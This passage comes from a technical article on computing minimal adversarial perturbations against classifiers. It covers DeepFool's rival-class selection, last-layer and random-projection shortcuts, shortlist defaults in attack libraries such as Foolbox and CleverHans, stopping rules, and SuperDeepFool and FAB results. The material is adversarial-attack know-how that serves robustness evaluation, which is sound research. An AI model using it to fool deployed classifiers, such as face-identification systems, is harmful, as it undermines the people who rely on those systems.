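4. Compute the chosen rival's gradient as $J_h^{\top}(w_c-w_k)$ and take the step.

The method makes $m$ backward passes instead of $K-1$. With 512 features and 100,000 classes, that is 195 times fewer, but with 2,048 features and 1,000 classes it is twice as many. These are pass counts rather than measured times. The third step adds about $Km^2$ multiplications, or 26 billion in the 100,000-class example. They form one large matrix product, which graphics cards handle well.

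Memory no longer grows with $K$ either, except for the weights the classifier already stores. For a 224 × 224 image and 512 features, $J_h$ takes 308 MB and $G$ about 1 MB. Both change with the input and must be recomputed at each step, so three steps take $3m$ passes.

The result is the same as the full set of backward passes would give, up to rounding. It is still a linearised distance, with all the weaknesses of DeepFool's choice of rival class.

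### Distance in feature space is not distance in input space

Measuring distances in feature space avoids computing $G$. Because the scores are linear in $h$, the $\ell_2$ distance from the current features to a tie with rival $k$ is $g_k(x)/\|w_c-w_k\|_2$, which requires no backward pass. *Fast Decision Boundary based Out-of-Distribution Detector* (2023) uses closed-form distances in this space to detect inputs unlike the training data. The method relies on the observation that the features of familiar inputs tend to lie further from the boundaries.

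Choosing a rival by feature distance can give the wrong one for a minimal perturbation. For example, with the same two features, rivals P and Q could each have a gap of 1, with weight differences of $(1,0)$ for P and $(0,2)$ for Q.

| Rival | Feature distance | Linearised input distance |
|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | 0.2 |
| Q | 0.5 | 0.5 |

Q is nearer in feature space, but P is nearer in input space because the first feature responds five times as strongly to changes in the input. The two rankings are certain to agree only if $G$ is a multiple of the identity, meaning that all the features respond equally strongly and in mutually perpendicular directions.

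Feature distances become useful when there is a limit on how fast the features can change. *Improved deterministic l2 robustness on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100* (2021) considers networks whose features are 1-Lipschitz, meaning that moving the input by some distance never moves the features by more than that distance. Ordinary networks don't guarantee this. In a 1-Lipschitz network, each gap changes by at most $\|w_c-w_k\|_2$ per unit of input distance, so the smallest feature distance over all the rivals is a lower bound on the true minimal distance. Computing this bound takes one forward pass for any number of classes. An attack gives an upper bound, so the true minimal distance lies between the two.

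Even in an ordinary network, a similar bound can rule out rivals within a single DeepFool step. Let $\sigma$ be the largest factor by which $J_h$ lengthens any input direction. A rival's linearised distance is at least its feature distance divided by $\sigma$. If this lower bound exceeds an exact linearised distance already found for another rival, there is no need to compute the first rival's gradient. Power iteration, which alternates forward-mode and backward passes, usually gives a good estimate of $\sigma$ within a few rounds. The estimate approaches $\sigma$ from below, so it should be rounded up. The test eliminates few rivals when one feature direction is far more sensitive than the rest, because $\sigma$ is then large.

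### Estimating all the norms from random directions

When $m$ is as large as $K$, the last layer gives no advantage, but random directions can still reduce the number of passes if an approximate ranking is enough to begin with.

The method relies on forward-mode differentiation. A forward-mode pass starts from a direction $u$ in input space, rather than from an output as a backward pass does, and computes how fast every score changes as the input moves along $u$. It carries a rate of change through the layers alongside each ordinary value, which takes roughly as much computation as two forward passes. *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* (2024) notes that it doesn't need to store intermediate activations. The result is $Ju$, which contains one directional derivative for each of the $K$ classes.

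Now draw each of the $d$ entries of $u$ independently from a standard normal distribution. Subtracting the entry of $Ju$ for rival $k$ from the entry for class $c$ gives $\nabla g_k\cdot u$. As a weighted sum of independent normal variables, it is itself normal, with mean zero and variance $\|\nabla g_k\|_2^2$. The mean of its square is therefore exactly the squared norm that the linearised distance requires. Averaging over $s$ independent directions gives the estimate

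$$\|\nabla g_k\|_2^2\;\approx\;\frac1s\sum_{i=1}^{s}\bigl(\nabla g_k\cdot u_i\bigr)^2 .$$

The square of a standard normal variable has mean 1 and variance 2, so the relative standard error of this average is $\sqrt{2/s}$, or 20% for 50 directions. Taking the square root roughly halves the relative error, so the norm and the linearised distance are each off by about 10%. This error doesn't depend on the number of pixels or on how the gradient is spread over them.

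The estimator is a standard tool in numerical linear algebra. *Make the most of what you have* (2025) derives it for a general matrix under the name Johnson–Lindenstrauss row-norm estimator. In *Randomized algorithms in numerical linear algebra for scientific computing*, Epperly, Kressner and Nakatsukasa (2026) list Jacobians among the matrices that one can usually access only through products with vectors. They also explain that the directions have to be random because, for any set of directions fixed in advance, some matrix has its important directions almost entirely outside their span.

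Estimating more norms takes few extra directions. *Querying a Matrix through Matrix-Vector Products* (2019) shows that a number of directions proportional to $\log K/\varepsilon^2$ is enough to estimate all $K$ row norms at once to within a factor of $1\pm\varepsilon$. Going from 1,000 classes to 100,000 therefore multiplies the requirement by about 1.7. *Randomized residual-based error estimators for parametrized equations* (2018) calculates that 17 directions can estimate the norms of a billion vectors to within a factor of ten, with a failure probability of one in 10,000. That estimate is far too rough for choosing a rival class.

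Most published work on random directions and network Jacobians instead estimates the combined size of all the rows. Hoffman and colleagues take random combinations of the outputs and run one backward pass for each. On average, $K$ times the squared length of the resulting gradient equals the sum of the squared row norms. Training therefore doesn't need $K$ backward passes per example, and with one combination per example it took about 1.3 times as long as usual. *Gradient Regularization Improves Accuracy of Discriminative Models* (2017) had already found that using such a projection instead of the full norm didn't reduce accuracy.

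A random combination of outputs mixes the classes, so we can't tell from the total which rival class is near. The randomness has to be on the input side to keep the classes separate. *Fast Jacobian-Vector Product for Deep Networks* (2021) uses random input directions, but then sums the squares over the outputs, because the goal is to detect failures in training generative networks. Keeping the terms of that sum separate gives the per-class estimate without extra computation.

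Hoffman and colleagues need only one random combination, partly because errors cancel across a mini-batch of 100 images. Finding the nearest rival class for a single image involves no such averaging, so 50 directions is a more realistic number.

Where forward mode is unavailable, ordinary forward passes can replace it. *Nuclear Norm Regularization for Deep Learning* (2024) estimates the combined Jacobian norm by adding a little Gaussian noise to the input and measuring the change in the outputs. Dividing each score's change by the noise scale approximates the same directional derivatives, again one per class. The noise must be small enough that the scores change nearly linearly, but large enough that rounding errors don't dominate the differences.

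### Rechecking the apparent winners

The rival with the smallest estimated distance is not necessarily the nearest, and its estimate is likely to be too low, because choosing the smallest estimate favors rivals whose distances are underestimated. With 50 directions, about one rival in a thousand has its squared norm overestimated by 73% or more, which underestimates its distance by at least 24%. Among 999 rivals, such an error can easily put the wrong class first.

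The step also needs the chosen rival's gradient, not just its length, and the random passes don't provide it. Fifty directional derivatives are enough to estimate the length to within 10%, but too few to determine the gradient's direction in a space of 150,528 dimensions. One can combine them into an unbiased estimate of the gradient, but *The Elements of Differentiable Programming* warns that this estimate has high variance, which increases with the dimension.

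The rival classes that appear closest each need an exact backward pass. To decide how many to check, one can sort the rivals by estimated distance, compute exact linearised distances in that order, and stop when 0.7 times the next estimate is larger than the smallest exact distance found so far.

The factor 0.7 comes from the fact that the sum of the squared normal variables follows a chi-squared distribution. With 50 directions, the chance that a given rival's true linearised distance is less than 0.7 times its estimate is just under 0.1%. The rule misses the nearest rival only if this happens to that rival, so the chance of a miss in one step is also below 0.1%, however many classes there are.

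The number of rechecks can grow with $K$. The factor of 0.7 admits most rivals whose distances are within about 40% of the smallest, and a classifier with many near-duplicate classes, such as similar breeds of dog, may have hundreds of such rivals. Using 200 directions tightens the rule by raising the factor to 0.85. If 20 rechecks are enough, 50 directions take 70 passes in total, compared with 999 for the full comparison at 1,000 classes. With ten classes, the shortcut is pointless because nine backward passes give the exact answer.

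Errors that all the rivals share don't matter, because they leave the ranking unchanged. In the extreme case where all the gap gradients are parallel, a single random direction ranks the rivals perfectly. Walker, Roddenberry and colleagues (2026), in *The Geometric Structure of Models Learning Sparse Data*, prove that parallel gradients are optimal for sparse training data, meaning data for which the classifier can adjust its loss on each example independently. If the Jacobian and offset at each training point are limited in size, the classifier with the lowest training loss has a Jacobian whose rows are all multiples of the input. In their MNIST experiment, however, the network moved away from this pattern as data augmentation made the training set denser, so a network trained on a large image collection may be far from it.

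### Perturbations measured in other norms

The Gaussian estimate works only for $\ell_2$. Under $\ell_\infty$, the linearised distance is the gap divided by the sum of the absolute values of the gradient's entries, and the gradient's Euclidean length doesn't determine that sum. For example, the gradients $(5,0)$ and $(3,4)$ both have length 5, but their absolute sums are 5 and 7.

Drawing the entries of $u$ from a Cauchy distribution solves this. The Cauchy distribution is bell-shaped like the normal, but extreme values are so common that it has no mean. A weighted sum of independent standard Cauchy variables is also Cauchy, with a scale equal to the sum of the absolute weights. The directional derivative $\nabla g_k\cdot u$ therefore has scale $\|\nabla g_k\|_1$, which is the required norm. The median of the absolute derivatives converges to this scale, but their average does not converge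 because of the extreme values.

The median is less efficient than the Gaussian estimate of an $\ell_2$ norm. For large $s$, its relative standard error is about $1.57/\sqrt{s}$, which is 22% with 50 directions, compared with 10% for the Gaussian estimate. The median needs about 250 directions to reach 10%. The rule for rechecking stays the same, but the factor of 0.7 must be replaced with one derived from the distribution of the median.

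Under $\ell_1$, the distance depends on the gradient's largest absolute entry. No comparable choice of random direction gives that entry from a few dozen passes, so an $\ell_1$ comparison requires computing the actual gradients.

The last-layer shortcut can supply those gradients for any norm. $G$ is enough only for $\ell_2$, but $J_h$ gives each gap's gradient as $J_h^{\top}(w_c-w_k)$. A program can compute these gradients for a block of rivals at a time, take the norm it needs and discard the block. With 512 features and a 224 × 224 image, each rival takes 77 million multiplications, so 100,000 rivals take about 7.7 trillion. That is no longer negligible, but far less than 100,000 backward passes through a large network. The gradients also make it possible to account for the valid pixel range, which can't be done with the norms alone.

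### Label sets of tens of thousands

Both shortcuts greatly reduce the number of passes when there are very many classes. The table below gives the number for one step, assuming 50 random directions and 20 rechecks, or nine rechecks when there are nine rivals. A forward-mode pass counts as one pass.

| Classes | One gradient per rival | Last layer, 512 features | Last layer, 2,048 features | Random directions and rechecks |
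|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 512 | 2,048 | 59 |
| 1,000 | 999 | 512 | 2,048 | 70 |
| 21,841 | 21,840 | 512 | 2,048 | 70 |
| 100,000 | 99,999 | 512 | 2,048 | 70 |

The random method takes the fewest passes from a thousand classes upwards, but the counts in the last column depend on how tightly the rivals cluster. If it needs 500 rechecks instead of 20, the last-layer method with 512 features takes fewer passes and is exact. For small inputs, a third exact method is to compute the entire Jacobian column by column with $d$ forward-mode passes, one per input value. A greyscale image of 28 × 28 pixels needs only 784 passes, however many classes there are.

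The last-layer shortcut suits face-identification networks trained with one class per person, because they can have far more classes than features. Many of these networks score a face by the cosine of the angle between its features and a stored vector for each person. These scores are linear in the features once those are scaled to length 1, so the derivation holds with $h(x)$ as the scaled features.

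Open-vocabulary models, which score an image against written descriptions instead of a fixed list of labels, often work in the same way. One part of the model turns the image into a vector, another does the same for each description, and the score is proportional to the cosine of the angle between them. The description vectors serve as the rows of $W$. Since $G$ depends on the image but not on the descriptions, it can be computed once for the original image and reused for any list of labels, so adding 10,000 descriptions requires no further backward passes through the image network for the first step. That step changes the image, so $G$ must then be computed again.

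A language model choosing its next token is also a classifier, usually with tens of thousands of classes. *Beyond Confidence* (2026) measures how sensitive the model's output is to changes in the last hidden state, the list of numbers that enters the final layer. It derives an exact formula for the combined norm of the Jacobian of the output with respect to that state, without statistical assumptions about the weights. The calculation is simpler for the scores, which are linear in the hidden state. Dividing each score gap by $\|w_c-w_k\|_2$ gives the exact distance in hidden-state space to the boundary with each rival token, with no backward passes. But the nearest hidden state at which the model would choose a different token may not correspond to any text.

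## Restricting each step to the likeliest classes

Most DeepFool software uses a simpler shortcut, computing gradients only for a shortlist of the $T$ rivals with the highest scores. Making this list takes no extra passes. Each step then needs $T$ backward passes instead of $K-1$, so a shortlist of nine needs nine backward passes whether the classifier has 1,000 classes or 100,000.

The restriction skips rivals with low scores because they have a wide gap to close and are therefore probably far away. However, the linearised distance to a rival is the gap divided by the norm of the gap's gradient, and the scores determine only the gap. If all the gap gradients had the same norm, the runner-up would always be nearest and $T=1$ would be enough. Otherwise, the runner-up's linearised distance can be up to $R$ times the smallest one, where $R$ is the ratio of the largest gradient norm to the smallest.

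In the three-rival example used to explain linearisation, the gaps at the origin are 1 for A, 2 for B and 3.4 for C, and the gradients have Euclidean norms of 1, 4 and 5. The table gives the size of the perturbation that DeepFool returns for each shortlist length, before the 2% overshoot.

| $T$ | Rivals compared | $\ell_1$ | $\ell_2$ | $\ell_\infty$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | A, B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
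| 3 | A, B, C | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.486 |

With $T=1$, the result is twice the minimum under $\ell_2$. With $T=2$, it is exact under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ but 3% too large under $\ell_\infty$, where the search finds the nearest rival only with $T=3$. A shortlist that is long enough for one norm may be too short for another.

A later correction may not repair the mistake. The multi-class version of Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues' SuperDeepFool first runs ordinary DeepFool, then projects onto the boundary of the class it reaches. If a shortlist of one class leads DeepFool to A, the projection also goes to A's boundary, and the perturbation's size remains 1.

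### Library defaults

Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues published pseudocode that loops over every class, and they don't mention a limit in their paper. However, in the copy of their code that CausalLearning keeps on GitHub, the Python and MATLAB versions both compare only ten classes by default. The demonstrations on ImageNet networks use that default, so the published ImageNet timings probably reflect nine rival classes per step, not 999.

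Three widely used attack libraries, Foolbox, the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox and CleverHans, have the same default under different names. So does a Hugging Face copy of the DeepRobust library's version.

| Software | Parameter | Default | When it chooses the shortlist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Authors' code, Python | `num_classes` | 10 | Once, at the original image |
| Authors' code, MATLAB | `labels_limit` | 10 | Once, at the original image |
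| CleverHans | `nb_candidate` | 10 | Again at every step |
| Foolbox | `candidates` | 10 | Not documented |
| Adversarial Robustness Toolbox | `nb_grads` | 10 | Not documented |

In the paper's code and in CleverHans, the ten classes include the current one, so $T$ is nine. Considering only the runner-up requires setting the parameter to 2, because a value of 1 leaves no other class to compare. The other two libraries describe their limit as applying to the most likely classes, which suggests that they count the same way.

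Choosing the shortlist again at every step takes no extra passes, because DeepFool already runs the network forward at each new point to check the decision. It can also change the result. In the variant of the example where B's score levels off, C is the nearest rival, at 0.68. With $T=2$, the refreshed and fixed shortlists both start with A and B, and the first two steps lead to $(0,\,0.75)$, where C has overtaken A. The refreshed shortlist then includes C and gives the same 0.815 as comparing all three rivals. The fixed shortlist still contains only A and B, so the next step goes towards B again and ends at $(0,\,0.875)$.

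That last point is misclassified as C, even though C was never on the fixed shortlist. The search checks the scores of all classes and stops when any class other than the original scores highest. The fixed shortlist only loosens the upper bound, which is 29% above the minimum instead of 20%.

ARES, another attack library, has no shortlist and computes a gradient for every class. Its documentation restricts the method to tasks with few classes. But its published code resets the best distance to infinity for each class in the loop, so every class replaces the one before it. The step then goes towards the last rival in the numbering, however far away it is. In the original three-rival example, this would be C, and the $\ell_2$ result would be 0.68 instead of 0.5.

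### A safe stopping rule

A fixed $T$ is a guess, but a bound on the gradients can show when it is safe to stop. Let $M$ be a number at least as large as the dual norm of every gap gradient. Then the linearised distance to rival $k$ is at least $g_k/M$, which requires only the score. The rule works as follows:

1. Sort the rivals by gap, smallest first.
2. Compute the first rival's gradient and record its linearised distance as the best so far.
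3. Divide the next rival's gap by $M$. If the result is at least the best distance so far, stop.
4. Otherwise, compute that rival's gradient, update the best distance if the new one is smaller, and return to step 3.

Stopping is safe because every remaining rival $j$ has a gap at least as large as the next one in the list:

$$\frac{g_j}{\|\nabla g_j\|_q}\;\ge\;\frac{g_j}{M}\;\ge\;\frac{g_{\text{next}}}{M}\;\ge\;\text{best so far}.$$

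In the three-rival example under $\ell_2$, the longest gradient gives $M=5$. A comes first, with a distance of 1. For B, $2/5=0.4$ is smaller than 1, so B could be nearer, and computing its gradient gives 0.5. For C, $3.4/5=0.68$ exceeds 0.5, so the rule skips C. The other norms have different values of $M$:

| Norm | $M$ | Best after A and B | Lower bound for C | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
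| $\ell_1$ | 4 | 0.5 | 0.85 | Skip C |
| $\ell_2$ | 5 | 0.5 | 0.68 | Skip C |
| $\ell_\infty$ | 7 | 0.5 | 0.486 | Compute C's gradient |

The rule thus correctly stops at two rivals under $\ell_1$ and $\ell_2$ and continues to the third under $\ell_\infty$. If $M$ is larger than necessary, the result is still correct but takes more gradients. With $M=10$ under $\ell_2$, for example, the bound for C falls to 0.34, so the rule has to check C. If $M$ is too small, the result can be wrong. With $M=1$, the rule would stop after A and return 1.

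Using the largest gradient norm seen so far as $M$ leads to that mistake in the example, because A's gradient has length 1. Multiplying the largest observed norm by a safety factor makes such errors less likely but doesn't rule them out.

For linear scores, the rule gives the exact minimum when inputs are unbounded, because the linearised distances are the true ones. If inputs are bounded, the best distance so far must belong to a point within the bounds. For instance, if $x_2$ cannot exceed 0.45, B's $\ell_1$ distance of 0.5 is unattainable, and using it to skip C would miss the true nearest rival.

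For a network, if $M$ bounds the gradients at the current point, the rule picks a rival with the smallest linearised distance, as a full DeepFool comparison would. For $\ell_2$, the factor $\sigma$ from the last-layer shortcut gives each rival its own bound, $\sigma\|w_c-w_k\|_2$, in place of a single $M$. The rivals must then be sorted in increasing order of gap divided by $\|w_c-w_k\|_2$, because the stopping argument requires the lower bounds to increase down the list.

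To rule out a rival's true boundary, $M$ must bound the gap gradients everywhere within the best distance found so far, not only at the original input. Suppose the three-rival example had a fourth rival, D, with score $-3.2+20x_1^2$. D's gradient is zero at the origin, and with $M=5$ the rule skips D because $3.2/5=0.64$ exceeds the best distance, 0.5. But D ties with the current class at a distance of 0.4. Within 0.5 of the origin, D's gradient reaches a length of 20, so a valid $M$ is at least 20. The lower bound for D is then at most 0.16, so the rule has to check D.

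Skipped rivals cannot improve the result if two conditions hold. First, $M$ must be a Lipschitz bound on the gaps throughout the region. Second, the best distance so far must come from a point that a forward pass confirms as misclassified, because a linearised distance may be too small. The search may still miss closer boundary points for the rivals it does examine.

Lipschitz bounds for networks tend to be loose, which limits the saving. If $M$ is ten times the runner-up's gradient norm and the runner-up is the nearest class, the rule can skip only classes with gaps at least ten times as large as the runner-up's. Many classes may have smaller gaps, in which case the rule still computes most of the gradients.

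### Choosing the length of the shortlist

Foolbox's documentation describes a small number of candidates as "usually sufficient and much faster" but gives no measurements. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues don't report how often the nearest class is among the ten with the highest scores, or how much the perturbation shrinks with a longer list. *Improved DeepFool* (Mikołajczyk, Duda and colleagues, 2025) tested several changes to DeepFool's steps on image sets with 200 and 100 classes, but kept the default of ten candidates throughout, so its results can't show how much the shortlist reduces accuracy.

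Mikołajczyk and colleagues report that unmodified DeepFool took between 1.6 and 2.6 steps on average, depending on the network and the images. With so few steps, refreshing the shortlist can do little to correct a poor initial one, so the class ranking at the original image matters most.

Anyone relying on a shortlist can test it on a random sample of, say, 200 images by computing the linearised distance to every rival at each original image and recording where the nearest rival ranks by score. The coverage of a shortlist of length $T$ is the share of images whose nearest rival is among the top $T$ by score. For 1,000 classes, this test takes about 200,000 backward passes, or 33 minutes at 10 milliseconds each. If the shortlist includes the nearest rival for all 200 images, the true miss rate is below about 1.5% with 95% confidence.

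Coverage alone can mislead because some misses cause much larger errors than others. In the three-rival example, a shortlist of two misses the nearest rival under $\ell_\infty$ but overestimates the distance by only 3%, while a shortlist of one under $\ell_2$ overestimates it by 100%. Dividing the smallest distance on the shortlist by the smallest over all rivals measures this error for each image. The few largest ratios matter as much as the median.

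These distances describe only the first step. One can measure the effect on the final perturbation by running the whole attack on the same images with shortlists of, for example, 1, 3, 9, 30 and 100 rivals, and comparing the results image by image. If the perturbations barely shrink when the shortlist grows from 9 to 100 rivals, the default is probably adequate for that network and norm.

The final perturbation doesn't always shrink as the shortlist grows, because DeepFool is greedy. In the variant where B's score levels off, a shortlist containing A and C would give the correct 0.68, and adding B would raise the result to 0.815 by sending the first two steps in the wrong direction. The smallest result found for each image is therefore worth keeping.

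### Near-synonymous labels

Large label sets often contain classes that are hard to tell apart. For example, the ImageNet label file that accompanies the DeepFool code has separate classes for cock and hen, and for electric ray and stingray. The nearest boundary for a photograph of a hen may well be the one with cock, because the two classes share most of their visual features and are both likely to score highly.

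Similar classes can also fill a shortlist without being nearest. If two classes respond to the same features, changing the input moves both scores together, so the gradient of the gap between them is small. Suppose the nine closest rivals by score for an image of a dog are other breeds, each with a gap of 1 and a gradient norm of 1, while an unrelated class has a gap of 3 and a gradient norm of 5. The breeds are all at a linearised distance of 1 and the unrelated class is at 0.6, but the default shortlist would contain only the nine breeds. Such a case is plausible because ImageNet has more than a hundred dog breeds.

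Whether a change from hen to cock should count as a failure depends on the purpose of the measurement. If confusing the two doesn't matter, they can be merged into a group, and the search is then for the smallest perturbation that changes the prediction to a class outside it. The simplest way to merge them is to give the group the highest score of any of its members. Merging cannot decrease the minimal distance, because any input that leaves the group is also misclassified under the original labels.

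Merging B with the current class in the original three-rival example raises the minimal $\ell_2$ distance from 0.5 to 0.684, although the classifier hasn't changed. The new distance is slightly larger than the 0.68 at which C ties with the original class, because B scores higher than C at that point. C has to beat both members of the group, which it first does at about $(0.467,\,0.5)$.

DeepFool needs three changes to handle a merged group of classes. At each step, it must measure score gaps from the group's highest-scoring member. It must continue until a class outside the group scores highest, and its shortlist must contain only classes outside the group. Removing the group's members from an existing list of nine isn't enough, because for an image of a dog, all nine might belong to the group.

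Another way to merge classes is to add their softmax probabilities, but this can change the decision before any perturbation. If the current class has a probability of 40% and two similar rivals have 30% each, the merged rivals have 60%, and the minimal distance drops to zero. Taking the rivals' highest score instead keeps the current class as the decision. A distance for merged classes is therefore hard to interpret unless the merging rule is stated.

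Instead of grouping labels, some evaluations count an input as misclassified only when the original class falls out of the top five. This changes the problem more than grouping does, because five other classes must score higher than the original class at the same point. The size of the minimal perturbation is then no longer the smallest of $K-1$ separate distances, and a step towards the nearest single boundary may make little progress.

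When comparing classifiers, it is best to fix the groups in advance from the labels' meanings. If the groups were based on each classifier's own confusions, a classifier that confuses more classes would get larger groups and therefore larger distances.

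## From the first misclassified point to a smaller perturbation

DeepFool stops at the first misclassified point it reaches, even if a closer one exists. SuperDeepFool (Abdollahpoorrostam et al.) and FAB (Croce and Hein) both continue from there. SuperDeepFool corrects the direction of the perturbation. FAB follows the boundary for a fixed number of iterations and gradually moves back towards the original input.

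### Two conditions for a minimal perturbation

When no pixel reaches the limit of its range, a minimal $\ell_2$ perturbation meets two conditions:

- It ends on the decision boundary. If it ended beyond the boundary, a slightly shorter perturbation in the same direction would also change the decision.
- It is perpendicular to the boundary at that point. If it met the boundary at a slant, sliding its end a little way along the boundary would bring it closer to the original input.

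The gradient of the gap is perpendicular to the boundary. For a perturbation $\delta$ that ends on the boundary with rival $k$, perpendicularity therefore means that

$$\cos\theta=\frac{-\,\delta\cdot\nabla g_k(x+\delta)}{\|\delta\|_2\,\|\nabla g_k(x+\delta)\|_2}=1 .$$

This condition can fail when pixel values are limited to a range. In the three-rival example with $x_2$ limited to at most 0.45, the nearest reachable tie is with C at $(0.533,\,0.45)$, 0.698 from the origin. The cosine there is 0.97, because the perpendicular route needs a larger $x_2$ than the range allows. Perpendicularity also requires a smooth boundary, and the boundary of a ReLU network has kinks where no single perpendicular exists.

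Checking both conditions can reveal that a perturbation is too large, but a perturbation can meet both without being minimal. In the original three-rival example, the point $(1,\,0)$ lies on the decision boundary with A, and the line from the origin to that point is perpendicular to the boundary. The minimal perturbation is half as long and leads to B.

### How DeepFool fares against both conditions

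Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues tested whether DeepFool's perturbations end on the boundary by attacking 1,000 CIFAR-10 images on a ResNet-18 network. They multiplied each perturbation by factors between 0 and 1 and recorded what share of the shortened versions still changed the decision. If the perturbations were minimal, that share would drop sharply as soon as the factor fell below 1. For DeepFool, the sharp drop came only at about 0.9, so many of the perturbations could have been roughly 10% shorter without changing direction.

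To test the angle, they shortened each perturbation until it ended on the boundary and measured its cosine there. The cosines did not cluster around 1. For three CIFAR-10 networks, they also measured the cosine where the unshortened perturbation ended.

| Network | DeepFool | SuperDeepFool |
|---|---|---|
| LeNet | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.14 | 0.72 |
| Wide ResNet-28-10 | 0.21 | 0.80 |

A cosine of 0.14 is an angle of 82 degrees, so on ResNet-18 DeepFool's perturbation runs almost parallel to the boundary. SuperDeepFool's 0.72 is much better but is still an angle of 44 degrees. These figures are rougher than the ones from the shortened perturbations, because the gradient at a point beyond the boundary can differ from the gradient on the boundary.

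If a perturbation overshoots the decision boundary, a line search can easily shorten it by looking for the crossing point between the original input and the misclassified one, using only forward passes. A wrong direction is harder to fix. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues added a line search to both attacks, and the results show how much of DeepFool's excess perturbation length comes from overshooting and how much from a wrong direction.

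| CIFAR-10 network | DeepFool | DeepFool with line search | SuperDeepFool with line search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally trained | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.09 |
| Adversarially trained, first | 1.02 | 0.87 | 0.73 |
| Adversarially trained, second | 1.73 | 1.40 | 0.91 |
| Adversarially trained, third | 1.36 | 1.13 | 1.04 |

On the normally trained network, the line search closes less than a third of the difference between DeepFool and SuperDeepFool. On the third adversarially trained network it closes almost three quarters. Anyone who runs DeepFool should add a line search, since it costs so little, but on ordinary networks most of the error seems to lie in the direction. (Only comparisons within a table are safe here. For the same normally trained architecture, another table in the paper gives DeepFool a median of 0.26.)

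### SuperDeepFool

SuperDeepFool alternates between reaching the boundary and correcting the angle:

1. Run DeepFool from the current point until the decision changes. Call the misclassified point $\tilde x$ and its class $l$.
2. Compute $w=\nabla f_l(\tilde x)-\nabla f_c(\tilde x)$, which is perpendicular to the boundary between $l$ and $c$.
3. Keep only the part of the perturbation that points along $w$, which gives the new point
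$$x+\frac{(\tilde x-x)\cdot w}{\|w\|_2^2}\,w .$$
4. If the new point is misclassified, stop. Otherwise return to step 1 from there.

If the boundary is flat and $\tilde x$ lies on it, step 3 lands on the closest point of that boundary. The variant of the three-rival example in which B's score levels off shows the effect. DeepFool wanders towards B, then reaches C's boundary at $(0.048,\,0.814)$, which is 0.815 from the origin. There $w=(3,4)$, and the projection gives $(0.408,\,0.544)$, at the true minimal distance of 0.68. (With DeepFool's usual 2% overshoot, the result is 0.694.)

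The projection needs the gradient of only one rival class, because a forward pass at $\tilde x$ has already identified the class $l$ that overtook $c$. One backward pass from $f_l-f_c$ then gives $w$, whether the classifier has ten classes or 100,000. The DeepFool steps before the projection still have to choose among rivals, so they account for all the growth in computation with $K$, and the choice of shortlist matters as much as it does for DeepFool alone.

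Each projection multiplies the length of the perturbation by the cosine of its angle to $w$. When the cosine is small, the new point usually falls back into the original class's region, and DeepFool has to run again. Projecting repeatedly without DeepFool steps wouldn't work. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that the perturbation then either becomes perpendicular to the boundary or shrinks to zero, and even a perpendicular one may end short of the boundary.

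They tried several ways of alternating the two operations on a small convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10.

| Method | Median $\ell_2$ size | Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| DeepFool | 0.15 | 14 |
| One DeepFool step, one projection | 0.13 | 22 |
| One DeepFool step, three projections | 0.14 | 26 |
| Three DeepFool steps, one projection | 0.11 | 30 |
| DeepFool to a crossing, one projection (SuperDeepFool) | 0.10 | 32 |

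SuperDeepFool's median perturbation is a third smaller than DeepFool's, but it uses 2.3 times as many gradients. Since a projection uses only one gradient, most of the 18 extra gradients presumably come from the DeepFool steps that follow it. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues speculate that repeated projections do worse because they undo DeepFool's progress towards the boundary.

The stopping rule can also end the search too early. If the original class's region is convex, the projected point always lies outside it, so the algorithm stops after a single projection whether or not a closer point exists. A line search then removes some of the excess length but doesn't change the direction. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove convergence for the DeepFool step and the projection separately, but not for the two combined.

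#### Results on ImageNet

The improvement is larger on ImageNet. On the normally trained ResNet-50, SuperDeepFool lowers the median from DeepFool's 0.31 to 0.09, using 37 gradients instead of 23. On an adversarially trained ResNet-50, it lowers the median from 1.36 to 0.80, using 49 gradients instead of 34. FAB's medians are within 0.01 of SuperDeepFool's on both networks, which is too small a difference to rank the two methods when the figures are rounded to two decimals.

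Comparing all the rival classes once on ImageNet takes 999 gradients, yet DeepFool's whole run reportedly took 23. Although the published pseudocode loops over every rival, the runs must have used a shortlist or counted a whole batch of gradients as one. A shortlist of nine would fit, because 23 gradients would then be about two and a half steps. If so, the ImageNet medians are upper bounds from a search that ignored most classes, and the experiment doesn't measure how much a longer shortlist would lower them.

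On the robust MNIST network, SuperDeepFool also raised the success rate from DeepFool's 93.4% to 100%. It cut the median perturbation size from 5.31 to 1.37, using 52 gradient computations instead of 43. FAB's median was 3.34 after 1,000 iterations.

#### Other norms and software

For $\ell_\infty$, the corrected perturbation has to change every pixel by the same amount, so step 3 becomes

$$x+\frac{(\tilde x-x)\cdot w}{\|w\|_1}\,\mathrm{sign}(w).$$

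On two robust CIFAR-10 networks, this version reduced DeepFool's median perturbation size from 0.031 to 0.019 and from 0.043 to 0.027. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues present it as a possible extension that needs fuller testing.

SuperDeepFool stops by itself, so users can't run it longer to get a smaller perturbation, as they can with attacks that run for a chosen number of iterations. Version 0.2.3 of *Adversarial Library* (2025), a collection of attack code, includes SuperDeepFool and a parallel version of DeepFool that stops separately for each image. This saves computation in large batches, where a few difficult images would otherwise keep the whole batch running.

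### FAB step by step

FAB keeps searching for a smaller perturbation after it finds a misclassified point. Let $x$ be the original input and $x_i$ the current point. Like DeepFool, FAB begins each iteration by linearising the gaps at $x_i$ and choosing the rival $s$ with the smallest linearised distance. The linearised boundary with $s$ is a hyperplane, which FAB uses differently from DeepFool.

**Projection within the pixel range.** Let $P(z)$ be the point on the hyperplane that is closest to $z$ and has every pixel within its range. FAB computes this point for both the current and the original input, which gives two moves:

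$$\delta_i=P(x_i)-x_i,\qquad \delta_{\text{orig}}=P(x)-x .$$

DeepFool ignores the range when it projects, and its implementations clip the result. In the example with $x_2$ limited to 0.45, clipping the $\ell_2$ step towards C gives $(0.408,\,0.45)$, where C still trails by 0.376. Projecting within the range gives $(0.533,\,0.45)$, where C ties exactly. Finding this point takes about as much computation as sorting the $d$ pixel values.

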